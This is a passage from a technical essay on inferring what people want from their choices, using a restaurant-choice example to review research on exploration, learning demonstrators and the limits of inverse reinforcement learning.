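| Cost of planning | Goes once the gain is worth working out | Reconsiders after a noticeable change | Buys it if it comes as a clear answer | Returns, since the comparison is now easy |
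| Neglect of information | Stays | Goes only once it looks worse than the new place | Pays too little | Returns |

The last column distinguishes between fewer explanations than one might hope. After a good meal, an open-minded diner returns whether or not she ever valued information. After a bad meal, nearly all of these diners go back to the old place. So when a forced trial leads to a lasting change, an observer can infer that the person had something to learn, but can infer little about why she had not learned it already.

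Prices are better evidence of why people don't explore. Anderson's participants offered too much for information but reported indexes that were too low, which fits ambiguity aversion but not neglect. Changing the horizon also distinguishes neglect from most of the other reasons not to explore, and an experimenter can turn that into a measurement.

### Asking the diner twice

Suppose an experimenter can set the old restaurant's success rate. She asks the diner for the lowest rate at which he would rather eat there tonight than at the new restaurant. She then sets the rate at random and sends him to the old restaurant if the rate is above his answer, and to the new one otherwise. He has no reason to lie, because a false answer could only send him to the restaurant he likes less.

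The experimenter asks once when the diner has 1 visit left. The diner can't use anything she learns on that visit, so an open-minded diner names 50%, the rate she expects from the new place.

The experimenter asks again with 4 visits left, after which the diner may eat wherever she likes. Let s be the old restaurant's rate. Staying is worth 4s. If the diner tries the new place and has a bad meal, she returns to the old one for 3s. If the meal is good, she goes again, and her last three visits are worth

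2/3 + 2/3 × (1.35 + 0.25s) + 1/3 × 2s = 1.567 + 0.833s

The term in brackets is the value of two visits after two good meals, when she returns to the old place only if the third is bad. She is indifferent when

0.5 + ½ × (1.567 + 0.833s) + ½ × 3s = 4s

which gives s = 0.616. An optimal open-minded diner therefore moves from 50% to 61.6%, and one who ignores information stays at 50%.

Answers in between reveal the weight w she gives to information. At her point of indifference, what she gives up tonight equals w times what she would gain later:

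(answer with 4 visits) − (answer with 1 visit) = w × (gain on later visits)

For an open-minded diner, the gain is 0.833 − 1.167s when s is between 53% and 60%. Above 60%, it is 0.783 − 1.083s, because she would give up on the new place slightly sooner. A diner who answers 50% and then 58% accepts a loss of 0.08 for a gain of 0.157, so her weight is about 0.5.

The test also works on the pessimist, who expects 25% from the new place. If she plans well, she answers 25% and then 31.6%. The low first answer shows that she expects little from the new place, and the rise shows that she values information. An evening at the old restaurant could not show both, because a pessimist who planned badly was just as likely to go there.

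### What the two answers leave open

The calculation assumes that the diner believes the same things about the new restaurant both times, understands how many visits she has left, and wants as many good meals as possible, counting later ones as much as tonight's. It also assumes that the experimenter knows how uncertain she is. Changing one assumption at a time gives these answers:

| Diner | 1 visit left | 4 visits left | Rise in points |
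|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded, full weight on information | 50% | 61.6% | 11.6 |
| Open-minded, half weight | 50% | 57.9% | 7.9 |
| Open-minded, no weight | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Full weight, has heard about eighteen meals | 50% | 51.8% | 1.8 |
| Full weight, counts each visit 0.7 times as much as the one before | 50% | 57.8% | 7.8 |
| Full weight, unknown odds cost her 0.1 on every visit | 40% | 51.6% | 11.6 |
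| Full weight, the first visit costs her an extra 0.1 | 40% | 56.9% | 16.9 |

Confident knowledge is the most serious problem. The diner who has heard about eighteen meals gives information its full weight, but an experimenter who assumed she was open-minded would estimate that weight at about 0.08. Averbeck shows that, for the optimal chooser, the rise depends on uncertainty as well as on the horizon, so a small rise can mean that the diner has little to learn. It would help to ask a third question, which is how likely she would think another good meal was after having one. The open-minded diner would say 67% and the informed one 52%.

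Impatience leads to almost the same choices as half-neglect. A discount factor of 0.7 per dinner, which may seem extreme over a few dinners, also describes someone who thinks she has a 30% chance of leaving town after each one. The experimenter can measure impatience separately by offering a choice between a chance of a good meal now and a better chance of one later, with nothing to learn from either.

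Ambiguity aversion and switching costs lower the first answer, so they look like pessimism. A discomfort that is the same on every visit doesn't change the rise from the first answer to the second, because it cancels out, as it does when the Horizon Task subtracts short games from long ones. A discomfort that disappears after the first visit produces the same two answers as the effort of finding the place, so those answers can't distinguish them. The price she would pay for a guide might distinguish them, because a guide removes the unknown odds but not the walk.

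We also can't tell from w how she thinks. A planner who uses the knowledge gradient, valuing information as if tonight were her last chance to learn, answers 60%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.75. Someone who plans only two visits ahead answers 55.6%. Asking again with 5 visits left would identify the two-visit planner, because her answer would stay the same, while a half-weight diner's would rise from 57.9% to 59.6%.

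Real answers are also noisy. If each answer has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two has a standard error of 4.2, and its 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. An interval that wide would barely distinguish an optimal diner from one who ignores information, and could not show where anyone falls between them. An experimenter would have to ask about many restaurants or compare groups of people.

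### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Asking more questions would remove some of these ambiguities, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that one kind remains even if an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. The observer knows only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any R, because a planner can be a rule that produces that behaviour whatever R is. The diner who names 50% both times might want good meals and neglect information. She might plan perfectly and want only to give those answers. She might also want bad meals and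 be reliably wrong about how to get them.

Scientists usually choose between such rivals by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this preference favours unrealistic explanations. "She wants to do whatever she does, and does it" takes little more code than a description of her behaviour, whereas a realistic account has to specify, in numbers, how strong each bias is and when it applies. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs, so simplicity does not distinguish what she wants from its opposite either. That realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture they support by argument, and the measure of length depends on the programming language. The proof that any reward can fit her behaviour does not depend on the conjecture or the choice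 of language.

Observers therefore need assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that do not come from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In the two-question test, for example, the experimenter assumed that the diner wants good meals. This kind of assumption is fairly safe in a paid laboratory task but less safe for commuters or restaurant customers, who may like their routines.

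### Learning how people plan from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two assumptions of this kind. They assumed either that the system knows what a person wants in some tasks and can learn from those tasks how she plans, or that she is close to optimal. Both approaches also required her to plan the same way in similar tasks.

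They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. A neural network learned the planner, and the researchers then inferred the rewards and measured how well someone would do by pursuing them. These are percentages of the highest possible reward:

| Demonstrator | Network assuming optimal planning | Network assuming noisy planning | Network that learned from tasks with known rewards | Exact calculation assuming optimal planning |
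|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and short-sighted | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 83.4 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner gave the best average. For the two noisy demonstrators in the table, it did much better than assuming optimal planning, but only a little better than assuming noisy planning. But for a short-sighted demonstrator without noise, the exact calculation did better despite its false assumption, because the network planned less accurately. When Shah and colleagues dropped both the known rewards and the starting assumption that demonstrators were nearly optimal, the average fell to between −4% and 3%. The system had learned essentially nothing about what anyone wanted, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

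The demonstrators could see the whole grid, so they had no reason to explore. For the diner, the task with known rewards could be a laboratory bandit that pays for each success, and a system could learn from her choices how much weight she gives to information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also relies on tasks with known rewards, but proposes training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a separate model of the planner. Both approaches require the person to behave similarly in the tasks with known rewards and elsewhere. Witte and colleagues found low correlations between tasks, which gives reason to doubt that people do.

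### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Any model of the demonstrator will be somewhat wrong, so designers need to know whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

They prove that when actions vary continuously, a model can be as close as one likes to a person's true behaviour and still produce a hugely wrong estimate of what she wants. The proof constructs a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Their encouraging result needs the probability of each action to respond smoothly to what the person wants. An action that has become less attractive as some reward rises, for example, must not become attractive again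 as it rises further. Then

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the true and assumed behaviour

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. Improving the model then reliably tightens the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues found that small gaps did not lead to large errors in simulated tasks or in a lunar-landing game with human players.

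The bound is weakest for questions about exploration. If the system assumes that the diner ignores information and errs at a fixed rate, the chance of seeing her at the old place is the same whether she expects 25% or 50% from the new one. Under that assumption, her behaviour does not depend on the expectation the system is meant to infer, so c is zero and the formula sets no limit on the error.

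Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic in general. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they analyse the standard models of behaviour and conclude that very mild errors in them, including errors in a parameter such as the discount rate, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They add in a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that a false account of someone's wants can be good enough for a system that only has to imitate her, provided it produces the right actions, but not for a system meant to find out what she wants.

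Some errors are harmless even then. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers demonstrators whose behaviour a slightly different reward would explain. If the system is wrong only about the noise level, it recovers the true reward multiplied by a constant. The Boltzmann rule uses only the product of the noise parameter and the payoffs, so a diner with α = 10 and restaurants that differ by 0.1 behaves exactly like one with α = 20 and restaurants that differ by 0.05. The system misjudges how much she cares about the difference but ranks the restaurants correctly.

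Neglect of information, by contrast, lowers the apparent value of unfamiliar options but not of familiar ones. Suppose a system correctly assumes Boltzmann choice and open-minded beliefs, but wrongly assumes that the diner gives information its full weight. To explain why she stays away, it has to infer a dislike of that first visit as large as the information value she ignored. That dislike equals 0.133 of a good meal when 4 visits are left and 0.47 when 10 are left, so the error from this one wrong assumption grows with the horizon.

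Beliefs are also hard to infer from behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its model of the world, including how it thinks things affect one another. Often several models fit the same behaviour, so the paper examines which actions remain possible under all of them, and a prediction can be a range. An observer of the diner could likewise report that she expects between 25% and 50% from the new restaurant, which is more honest than giving a single figure.

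A person's bias can make it easier to infer what she wants or thinks, if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whichever reward she prefers, while an over-optimistic one takes the risk and heads for her preferred reward, so the observer learns which it is. Neglecting exploration can have the same effect. With 10 visits left, an optimal diner tries the new restaurant whether she expects 50% or 65% from it. A diner who ignores what she could learn from a visit goes only if she expects more than the old place's 60%, so her visit is better evidence of her opinion.

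### Is ambiguity aversion a preference or a mistake?

A diner with 4 visits left who dislikes unknown odds may stay at the old restaurant and lose 0.033 of a good meal on average. Whether she has explored too little depends on whether that dislike is part of what she wants.

Her dislike of unknown odds is arguably a mistake because it can make her prices inconsistent. Suppose she holds two tickets, one worth a good dinner if her meal at the new place is good, and the other worth a good dinner if it is bad. She values each at only 0.4 of a good dinner because the odds are unknown. Together the tickets guarantee a good dinner, so if she sells each for 0.41, she gives up a certain dinner for 0.82 of one. No single estimate of the chance of a good meal could justify both prices, because the chances of a good and a bad meal must add up to 1.

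Her defenders can reply that she will refuse the first sale if she plans for the worst case, because she values the pair at exactly 1, since together they pay 1 whatever the odds are. She loses only if she considers each sale by itself. Pourbabaee treats the dislike as legitimate whether it is part of the person's preferences, as in economic theories that derive it from axioms about choice, or a precaution against a model of the world that could be wrong. A doctor choosing between a proven treatment and a new one that might kill some patients has reason to give the worst case extra weight.

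Explaining the argument to the diner and seeing whether she changes her mind is not a decisive test. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles with known odds. People disagreed about which choice was rational, and some switched after hearing a case for one side, so their considered view depended partly on which argument they had heard.

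Whether she is making a mistake depends largely on whether the unknown odds make her uncomfortable. If the discomfort spoils her evening by a tenth of a good meal, it is a reason to stay away, like a long walk or a high price, and with 4 visits left she is right to do so. If she enjoys the evening just as much and merely gives bad possibilities extra weight when she chooses, she gains nothing by missing the meals, and the case for calling it a mistake is much stronger, at least when the worst that can happen is a poor dinner. Her choices could be identical in the two cases. With 10 visits left, she should go in either case, because the gain of 0.37 exceeds a discomfort of 0.1 that fades after the first visit.

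## Learning from people who are still learning

The observers in earlier examples mostly watched the diner stay at her usual restaurant. If she tries the new one, her next choice is evidence of how she liked it, even to an observer who never sees her eat.

Suppose she has 4 visits left, is open-minded and follows the best plan, which starts at the new restaurant. If she is back at the old place on the second evening, her first meal must have been bad, and the observer's estimate of the new restaurant's success rate falls to 1/3. If she goes to the new restaurant twice and then leaves, she had one good meal and one bad one, and the estimate is 1/2. If she is still at the new restaurant on the third evening, she had two good meals, and the estimate is 3/4. An observer who saw only the third evening, and found her at the old place, could not tell whether she had left the new one after one meal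 or two, so his estimate would be 3/8.

An observer who thinks her opinions are already settled will misread the same record. Suppose he treats all four evenings as Boltzmann choices with α = 10, based on fixed opinions of the two restaurants. If she visits the new place once and the old one three times, he infers a difference of ln(3)/10 = 0.11 and puts the new restaurant at 0.49, when the correct estimate is 0.33. If she visits each twice, he infers that she likes them equally and puts the new one at 0.6, when the correct estimate is 0.5. He overrates the new restaurant in both cases because he takes her early visits as signs that she liked it, when she was only finding out whether she did.

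### When a learner reveals more than an expert

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured both effects with simulated people. Their observer sees what a person does and what happens as a result, but not how much she values it. For each candidate set of preferences, the observer's program does the following:

1. It starts a simulated learner with the same initial estimates as the person.
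2. It calculates how probable the person's next series of actions would be for that learner.
3. It works out how rewarding the results would have been under the candidate preferences, and updates the learner's estimates accordingly.
4. It repeats this for every series of actions, multiplies the probabilities together and applies Bayes' rule.

The method assumes that the observer knows how the person learns and where her estimates began.

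Their smallest example has two actions. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. The observer sees the person act twice and wants to know which fruit she prefers. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and that she values her preferred fruit at 1 and the other at −1. If ε is 0 and she already knows how the actions work, she picks the right one 88% of the time, so each choice is good evidence of her taste. If ε is one half, both actions give her the same chance of getting each fruit, so she has no reason to favour either and the observer learns nothing about her taste from her choices.

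A learner starts with no opinion, so her first action is uninformative. But if she gets her preferred fruit, her estimate for that action rises to 1 and she repeats it with probability 0.73, compared with 0.27 if she gets the other fruit. An observer who sees a banana followed by the same action again should therefore raise the probability that she prefers bananas from 50% to 73%. This inference works for any value of ε. Even if the action had nothing to do with which fruit she got, she wrongly credits it for the result, so her decision to repeat it is still evidence of which fruit she prefers.

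Giles and Chan also built an environment with four possible sets of preferences, all of which would lead a settled person to behave the same way. Watching her could not raise the probability of the true set above the initial 25%. When they simulated a learner with α = 5 and watched 500 attempts, the probability approached 100%.

Giles and Chan constructed that environment to favour the learner, so the results in a more ordinary setting matter more. In a grid of 25 squares with one hole and two rewards of unknown size, learners revealed more than settled people when choices were noisy (α = 2), but less when choices were precise (α = 10). In small random environments, a single attempt by a learner was less informative than one by a settled person, but 200 attempts by a learner could be more informative in total. Giles and Chan explain that a settled person keeps repeating the same near-best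 behaviour, while a learner reacts to many different experiences, and each reaction reveals a little about how she valued that experience.

The benefit depends on the observer knowing that the person is still learning. In the grid, 25 combinations of rewards were possible, so the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. When the observer wrongly treated a learner as settled, that probability was barely above 4% after 181 attempts. Treating a settled person as a learner was about as bad. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did much less harm. The learners differed in a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, that sets how far they credit an action with rewards that arrive later. For a learner with λ = 0.5, the probability of the true combination reached at least 20% whenever the observer assumed a λ between 0 and 0.8.

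Even when a learner's behaviour was wrongly treated as settled, inferences from it improved as she approached her final behaviour. Giles and Chan regard this result as support for the common practice of letting people practise before recording them. This removes the misleading choices, but it also discards evidence that a better model could use.

All the people in these tests were simulated, and they explored only through noise in their choices. Giles and Chan acknowledge that such a learner may explore too little to ever behave well. Their program could still learn from her if its model of how she learns were right. But it would have no evidence about results she never experienced, so it would keep its initial beliefs about them.

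### Reading the gap from the moment of giving up

In 1998 Russell asked whether an observer could work out what someone wants "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues answered this for bandit problems in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021). Their observer sees which option the demonstrator picks each time, but never sees a payoff, and has to estimate the average payoff of every option. If the demonstrator already knows the best option and always picks it, the observer learns only that the others are worse. If she is still exploring, the observer can also estimate how much worse each one is from how long she takes to abandon it.

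One of their demonstrators uses successive elimination. She tries every remaining option in turn, keeps an average for each, and drops an option once its average is clearly below the best. With T choices in all, an option that she has tried n times has a margin of error of

C = √(2 ln T ÷ n)

and she drops it when its average trails the best by 2C. Just before she drops it, the difference was smaller than 2C, and now it is at least 2C. An observer who knows her rule can therefore estimate the gap as 2C at that moment.

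Suppose a diner with 10,000 dinners ahead follows this rule with two unfamiliar restaurants. If she drops one after visiting each 205 times, the estimated gap between them is 0.6, and if she drops it after visiting each 819 times, the estimated gap is 0.3. Few people would visit a disappointing restaurant even 205 times.

The other demonstrator uses an upper-confidence rule. She adds a margin to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. An option's margin shrinks as she tries it. The observer finds the last time she picked an inferior option before returning to her favourite. The two options' totals were almost equal then, so the difference between their margins is close to the difference between their averages.

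Guo and colleagues prove that, for both kinds of demonstrator, the observer's average error for an option shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the demonstrator tries it. That is nearly as good as seeing every payoff she received. The observer must know her rule and the average payoff of the best option. Without the exact size of her margins, the observer can still compare gaps, for example that one restaurant falls short of the best by twice as much as another.

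Knowing only that a diner explores efficiently is not enough to infer how much better one restaurant is than another. An observer who assumes that the number of visits is inversely proportional to the squared gap, as it roughly is for good exploration rules, can make errors that never shrink. Some reasonable demonstrators reveal almost nothing about the size of the gap. A diner might visit each restaurant a fixed number of times, regardless of the food, and then eat at her favourite forever. Her choices would show which restaurant she liked best but not by how much.

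No method can escape the need for trials. Guo and colleagues prove that for any demonstrator and any estimator, there are two possible sets of payoffs such that, in at least one of them,

average error for an inferior option ≥ (1/16) × min(1/√n, 1)

If the demonstrator hardly ever tries the option, the limit stays at 1/16 no matter how long the observer watches. It also follows that, with two options, the observer can halve his error only if the demonstrator loses about four times as much by exploring.

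The method was tested on simulated choices between ways of charging a battery, using payoffs based partly on real measurements. Estimates of battery life improved as the record of choices grew. The method suits this problem because the demonstrator is a computer program whose exploration rule the observer can look up, which isn't possible with a human demonstrator such as a diner.

### Inferring rewards from improvement

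In *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019), the demonstrator faces a longer task, such as crossing a grid or controlling a simulated robot, and the observer watches her get better at it. The observer assumes that each new way of acting is a "soft improvement" on the last. If Q₁(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on in the old way, she next chooses that action with probability proportional to exp(α × Q₁(s, a)). (Q₁ also includes a bonus for keeping her choices varied.)

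Under this assumption, two successive ways of acting, π₁ and π₂, are enough to recover a reward function:

r(s, a) = (1/α) × [ln π₂(a | s) + γ × (expected divergence of π₂ from π₁ in the next situation)]

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure used earlier, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. The recovered reward may differ from the true one by amounts that cancel out over time and do not affect which behaviour is best. In practice the observer has only samples of behaviour, so Jacq and colleagues first estimate each way of acting and then fit one reward function to all the changes from one to the next.

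The observer can use the recovered reward to outperform the learner it watched. In a small grid where the observer knew both ways of acting exactly, the learner's score rose from −19.7 to 0.72, and an observer that optimised the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible. When the observer had only samples, it beat three of four kinds of learner on average, including one whose improvements were random. It scored slightly less (3.65 against 3.99) than the fourth, which used Q-learning, a standard method that updates value estimates by trial and error.

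For the robot tasks, Jacq and colleagues set the learner's first recorded performance to 0 and the last to 1. The observer scored 1.54, 1.40 and 1.53 on three tasks. It scored −0.99 on the fourth, which used a hopping robot, possibly because the robot often fell early in training and the observer wrongly inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

Soft improvement requires the learner to evaluate every action correctly, including those she seldom takes. The open-minded diner cannot do this before she has tried the new restaurant. If she considers only tonight's meal and α = 10, she chooses the old restaurant with probability 0.73. The formula then returns a reward difference of 0.1 in favour of the old restaurant, but this reflects only how much she expects to like each one.

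Later methods change what the observer sees or knows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) recovers the reward that explains a series of updates to how the learner acts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only the states and actions recorded while she learns, but assumes that her learning rate is small and known to the observer.

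### Two kinds of learner and what they reveal

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can guarantee without knowing the learner's exact learning rule. After each of the learner's choices, the observer guesses how rewarding every action is. The paper considers two broad assumptions about the learner.

A no-regret learner eventually does almost as well as if she had known the best action from the start. Let R*(a) be the true reward of action a, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be her choices. Her regret after T choices is

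T × (highest R*) − [R*(a₁) + … + R*(a_T)] ≤ f(T)

and she is a no-regret learner if f(T)/T shrinks to zero. For example, suppose one restaurant is worse by 0.3 and a diner has eaten there 10 times in her first 100 dinners and 100 times in her first 10,000. Her total regret has grown from 3 to 30, but her average loss has fallen from 0.03 to 0.003 per dinner.

A learner who converges to Boltzmann choice picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(α × R̂ₜ(a)), where R̂ₜ is her current estimate of the rewards. Her estimates improve quickly enough that

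(largest error in R̂₁) + … + (largest error in R̂_T) ≤ f(T)

where f(T) grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. Her estimates become accurate, but her choices stay noisy. If the restaurants differ by 0.3 and α = 10, she keeps going to the worse one on 4.7% of evenings. Her average loss never falls below 0.014, so she is not a no-regret learner. Her continuing mistakes are useful to the observer, because their frequency shows how much worse she thinks the other restaurant is.

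| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Learner who converges to Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| The probabilities of Boltzmann choice under the true rewards | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The reward values | Impossible in general | Possible, once she has tried every action |

The same pattern holds for tasks with several situations, where the observer has to make a guess for each.

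### Copying the last action

An observer trying to find a no-regret learner's best action can guess that her last action has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. Acting on that guess means copying her one step late. Before the learner's first choice, the observer has to guess blindly, which loses at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. After that, each copied action loses what the learner lost when she took it. The total loss is therefore at most 1 + f(T), and the average loss shrinks to zero whenever hers does. With several situations, the observer copies her last action in each, and the blind guesses lose at most 1 per situation.

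A simple example proves that an observer cannot recover reward values from a learner's choices. Suppose the learner always takes the same action. She has no regret if that action has a reward of 1 and the alternative 0, or if both have a reward of ½. The observer sees the same choices in both cases, so he must make the same guess. Each action's reward differs by ½ between the two cases, so the guess for it must be wrong by at least ¼ in one of them, however much data the observer has.

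This example also shows that a learner can satisfy the no-regret assumption without exploring. The assumption constrains how well she does with the rewards she actually faces, so she can meet it if she happens to pick the best action at the start and never tries another.

### Recovering values from frequencies

A learner who converges to Boltzmann choice gives every action some probability, so the observer can use how often she takes each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose the rewards that would make Boltzmann choice produce the observed shares. With two options, the difference in reward is

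R(1) − R(2) = (1/α) × ln(share of option 1 ÷ share of option 2)

Suppose the new restaurant's true rate is 90% and the diner's estimates have converged. With α = 10, she eats there on about 95.3% of evenings, and the formula correctly gives a difference of 0.3. The observer must know α and needs a fixed reference point, because adding the same amount to both rewards would not change her choices.

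The accuracy of this method depends on the least popular option. Let K be the number of options, and let κ be the smallest share of choices that any option has now or would have under the true rewards. With probability 1 − δ, the error in each reward after t choices is at most

(2/(ακ)) × √(2 ln(2KT/δ) ÷ t) + (1/κ) × f(t)/t

The square-root term covers the difference between the observed shares and the learner's actual choice probabilities, and the other term covers the errors in her own estimates. Both shrink as t grows, as long as κ does not become too small.

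The bounds can shrink very slowly. In the diner's case, κ is about 0.047. Even if her estimates had been perfect throughout, the bound after 1,000 dinners would allow an error of 0.63 with δ = 0.05, which is twice the difference the observer wants to measure. After 100,000 dinners, it would allow an error of about 0.08. Actual errors would usually be smaller, but the guarantee is of little use to an observer of one person's dinners.

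Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can also recover the Boltzmann choice probabilities, with a total error that grows only with the square root of T. They prove that this would also give a guarantee for the best action. A weaker guarantee already seems to follow from their result on reward values, because if every estimate is within e of the truth, the option that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best one. But both this guarantee and the result on reward values apply only after the person has tried every option. The researchers also leave open whether their bounds are as tight as possible, whether the results extend to random payoffs, and how to treat people whose limited abilities prevent their estimates from ever becoming accurate.

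### A diner who never tries the better restaurant

Suppose the new restaurant would please the diner 90% of the time, but she never goes. She loses an average of 0.3 of a good meal on each visit to the old place, so her regret after T visits is 0.3T, or 300 after 1,000 visits. Her average loss stays at 0.3 instead of falling towards zero, so she is not a no-regret learner.

The copying result still holds if f(T) is set to 0.3T, but then it guarantees only that the observer will do about as badly as she does, recommending the old restaurant every night. He also can't tell from watching her whether she is a no-regret learner. If the new restaurant's rate were 30%, she would be one, and her record would look exactly the same. Assuming that she has no regret therefore amounts to assuming that the old restaurant is better, which is what he was trying to find out.

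Her choices also fail to converge to Boltzmann choice. She expects 50% from the new restaurant when the true figure is 90%, so her estimate is off by 0.4 every evening and the errors add up to 0.4T over T evenings. The guarantee for reward values applies only once she has tried every option, and she never does. If the observer used the formula anyway, he would infer that she dislikes the new restaurant infinitely, because its share of her choices is zero.

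Under the Boltzmann model, noise would eventually take such a diner to the new place, but how long that takes depends heavily on the amount of noise. With α = 10 and a myopic comparison, the chance that she stays away for 10 evenings in a row is only about 4%. With α = 50, her choices are less noisy, and her first accidental visit takes about 150 evenings on average. If that meal is bad, her estimate falls to 1/3, and she returns by accident about once in 600,000 evenings. The model still predicts that she will learn the truth, but not within her lifetime. This is the hot stove effect with almost no noise to correct it. People also tend to repeat their last choice, so they make fewer accidental visits than the model predicts.

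Even people who explore as much as they should can violate both assumptions. In the earlier example, a diner who values each visit 0.9 times as much as the previous one is right to abandon the new restaurant after a bad first meal. If 80% of its meals are actually good, one in five such diners will abandon it and lose 0.2 on every later visit, so the average loss across all of them never falls below about 0.04.

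| Method | What it would conclude about a restaurant she never tried |
|---|---|
| Giles and Chan | Keeps its initial beliefs about how much she would like it |
| Guo and colleagues | Makes no valid estimate, since their demonstrators try every option |
| Jacq and colleagues | Treats her expectation as the truth |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, no regret | Infers that it is no better than the old place |
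| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Boltzmann | Gives no guarantee, and its formula implies infinite dislike |

A single visit can mislead the observer even more than no visits. Suppose she goes once, has a bad meal and spends the other 99 evenings at the old place. The Boltzmann formula with α = 10 gives a difference of ln(99)/10 = 0.46, so the observer would estimate the new restaurant's success rate at 14% when it is actually 90%. The elimination rule, applied to someone with 10,000 dinners who gives up after one try, implies a gap of 8.6. No gap between two success rates can exceed 1, so the observer would at least know that his model of her was wrong.

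### What a guarantee for under-explorers could assume

One approach is to estimate what the learner believes instead of what is true. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, estimate how much worse a learner thinks each option is than her favourite. They assume that she chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on her estimates and her uncertainty, as in Thompson sampling. The observer has to know her initial uncertainty and how variable the payoffs are. He can then work out her current uncertainty from how many times she has tried each option.

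Suppose the diner is certain of the old restaurant's value, and her estimate of the new one's has a standard deviation of 0.289. Under a version of their rule that uses a normal distribution, she picks the new restaurant 36.5% of the time. That probability corresponds to −0.346 on the standard normal scale, and multiplying 0.346 by 0.289 recovers the 0.1 by which she thinks the new restaurant is worse.

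The calculation becomes unstable when she strongly favours one option. Mistaking a probability of 36% for 37% changes the inferred gap by less than 0.01, but mistaking 1% for 2% changes it by 0.08. Petriconi and colleagues therefore count errors only when she picks something other than her most frequent choice and both options had a reasonable probability. A diner who always eats at her usual restaurant provides no such occasions, so her total error is zero by definition, although the observer has learned nothing.

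They also keep the no-regret assumption, which ensures that the fraction of choices going to other options shrinks in the long run. Recovering her beliefs instead requires accurate choice probabilities and a good model of how she chooses. In one of their simulations, the observer estimated those probabilities from batches of 500 to 2,000 choices during which the learner did not update her beliefs. A real diner would update her beliefs long before making that many choices. A system that assumed Thompson sampling would also misread a diner who ignored her uncertainty.

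Instead of assuming no regret, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the observer an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. The observer keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within her limit.

In the diner's case, suppose the observer knows that the old restaurant succeeds 60% of the time and that she loses at most 0.1 per visit by always eating there. The new restaurant's success rate could then be anything up to 70%. If the limit on her loss were zero, which is the usual assumption of optimal behaviour, the rate could be at most 60%. If the limit were 0.4 or more, the observer could not rule out any rate. If another diner with the same tastes always ate at the new restaurant and also lost at most 0.1 per visit, its rate would have to be at least 50%.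 From both diners' choices, the observer could infer that the rate is between 50% and 70%.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards, as long as the limits are correct. A new demonstrator always shrinks the set if she spends enough time on things nobody else had tried and her limit is low enough. The observer can come close to the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal if some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and their limits are low. This is also possible without a near-optimal demonstrator if their behaviour is varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards and their limits are close to their true losses.

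This comes closer to a guarantee for under-explorers because it allows someone to keep losing forever. But it needs a trustworthy limit. Laboratory studies could suggest how much people typically lose by exploring badly, but an observer can't know how much this diner loses by staying at her usual restaurant without knowing how much she would like the new one. Pooling demonstrators also assumes they want the same things, which is more plausible for people performing a shared task than for people choosing dinner.

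Similarity between options could supply some of the missing evidence. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) treats payoffs as depending on measurable features of each option, and estimates the person's initial beliefs separately from the true effect of those features. If the diner has learned from other restaurants that she likes spicy food, an observer could predict that she would like an untried restaurant that serves it, even if she expects not to. The lower limit that Guo and colleagues prove does not rule this out, because it applies to options that reveal nothing about one another. The prediction would fail if she would enjoy the new restaurant for something she had never encountered elsewhere.

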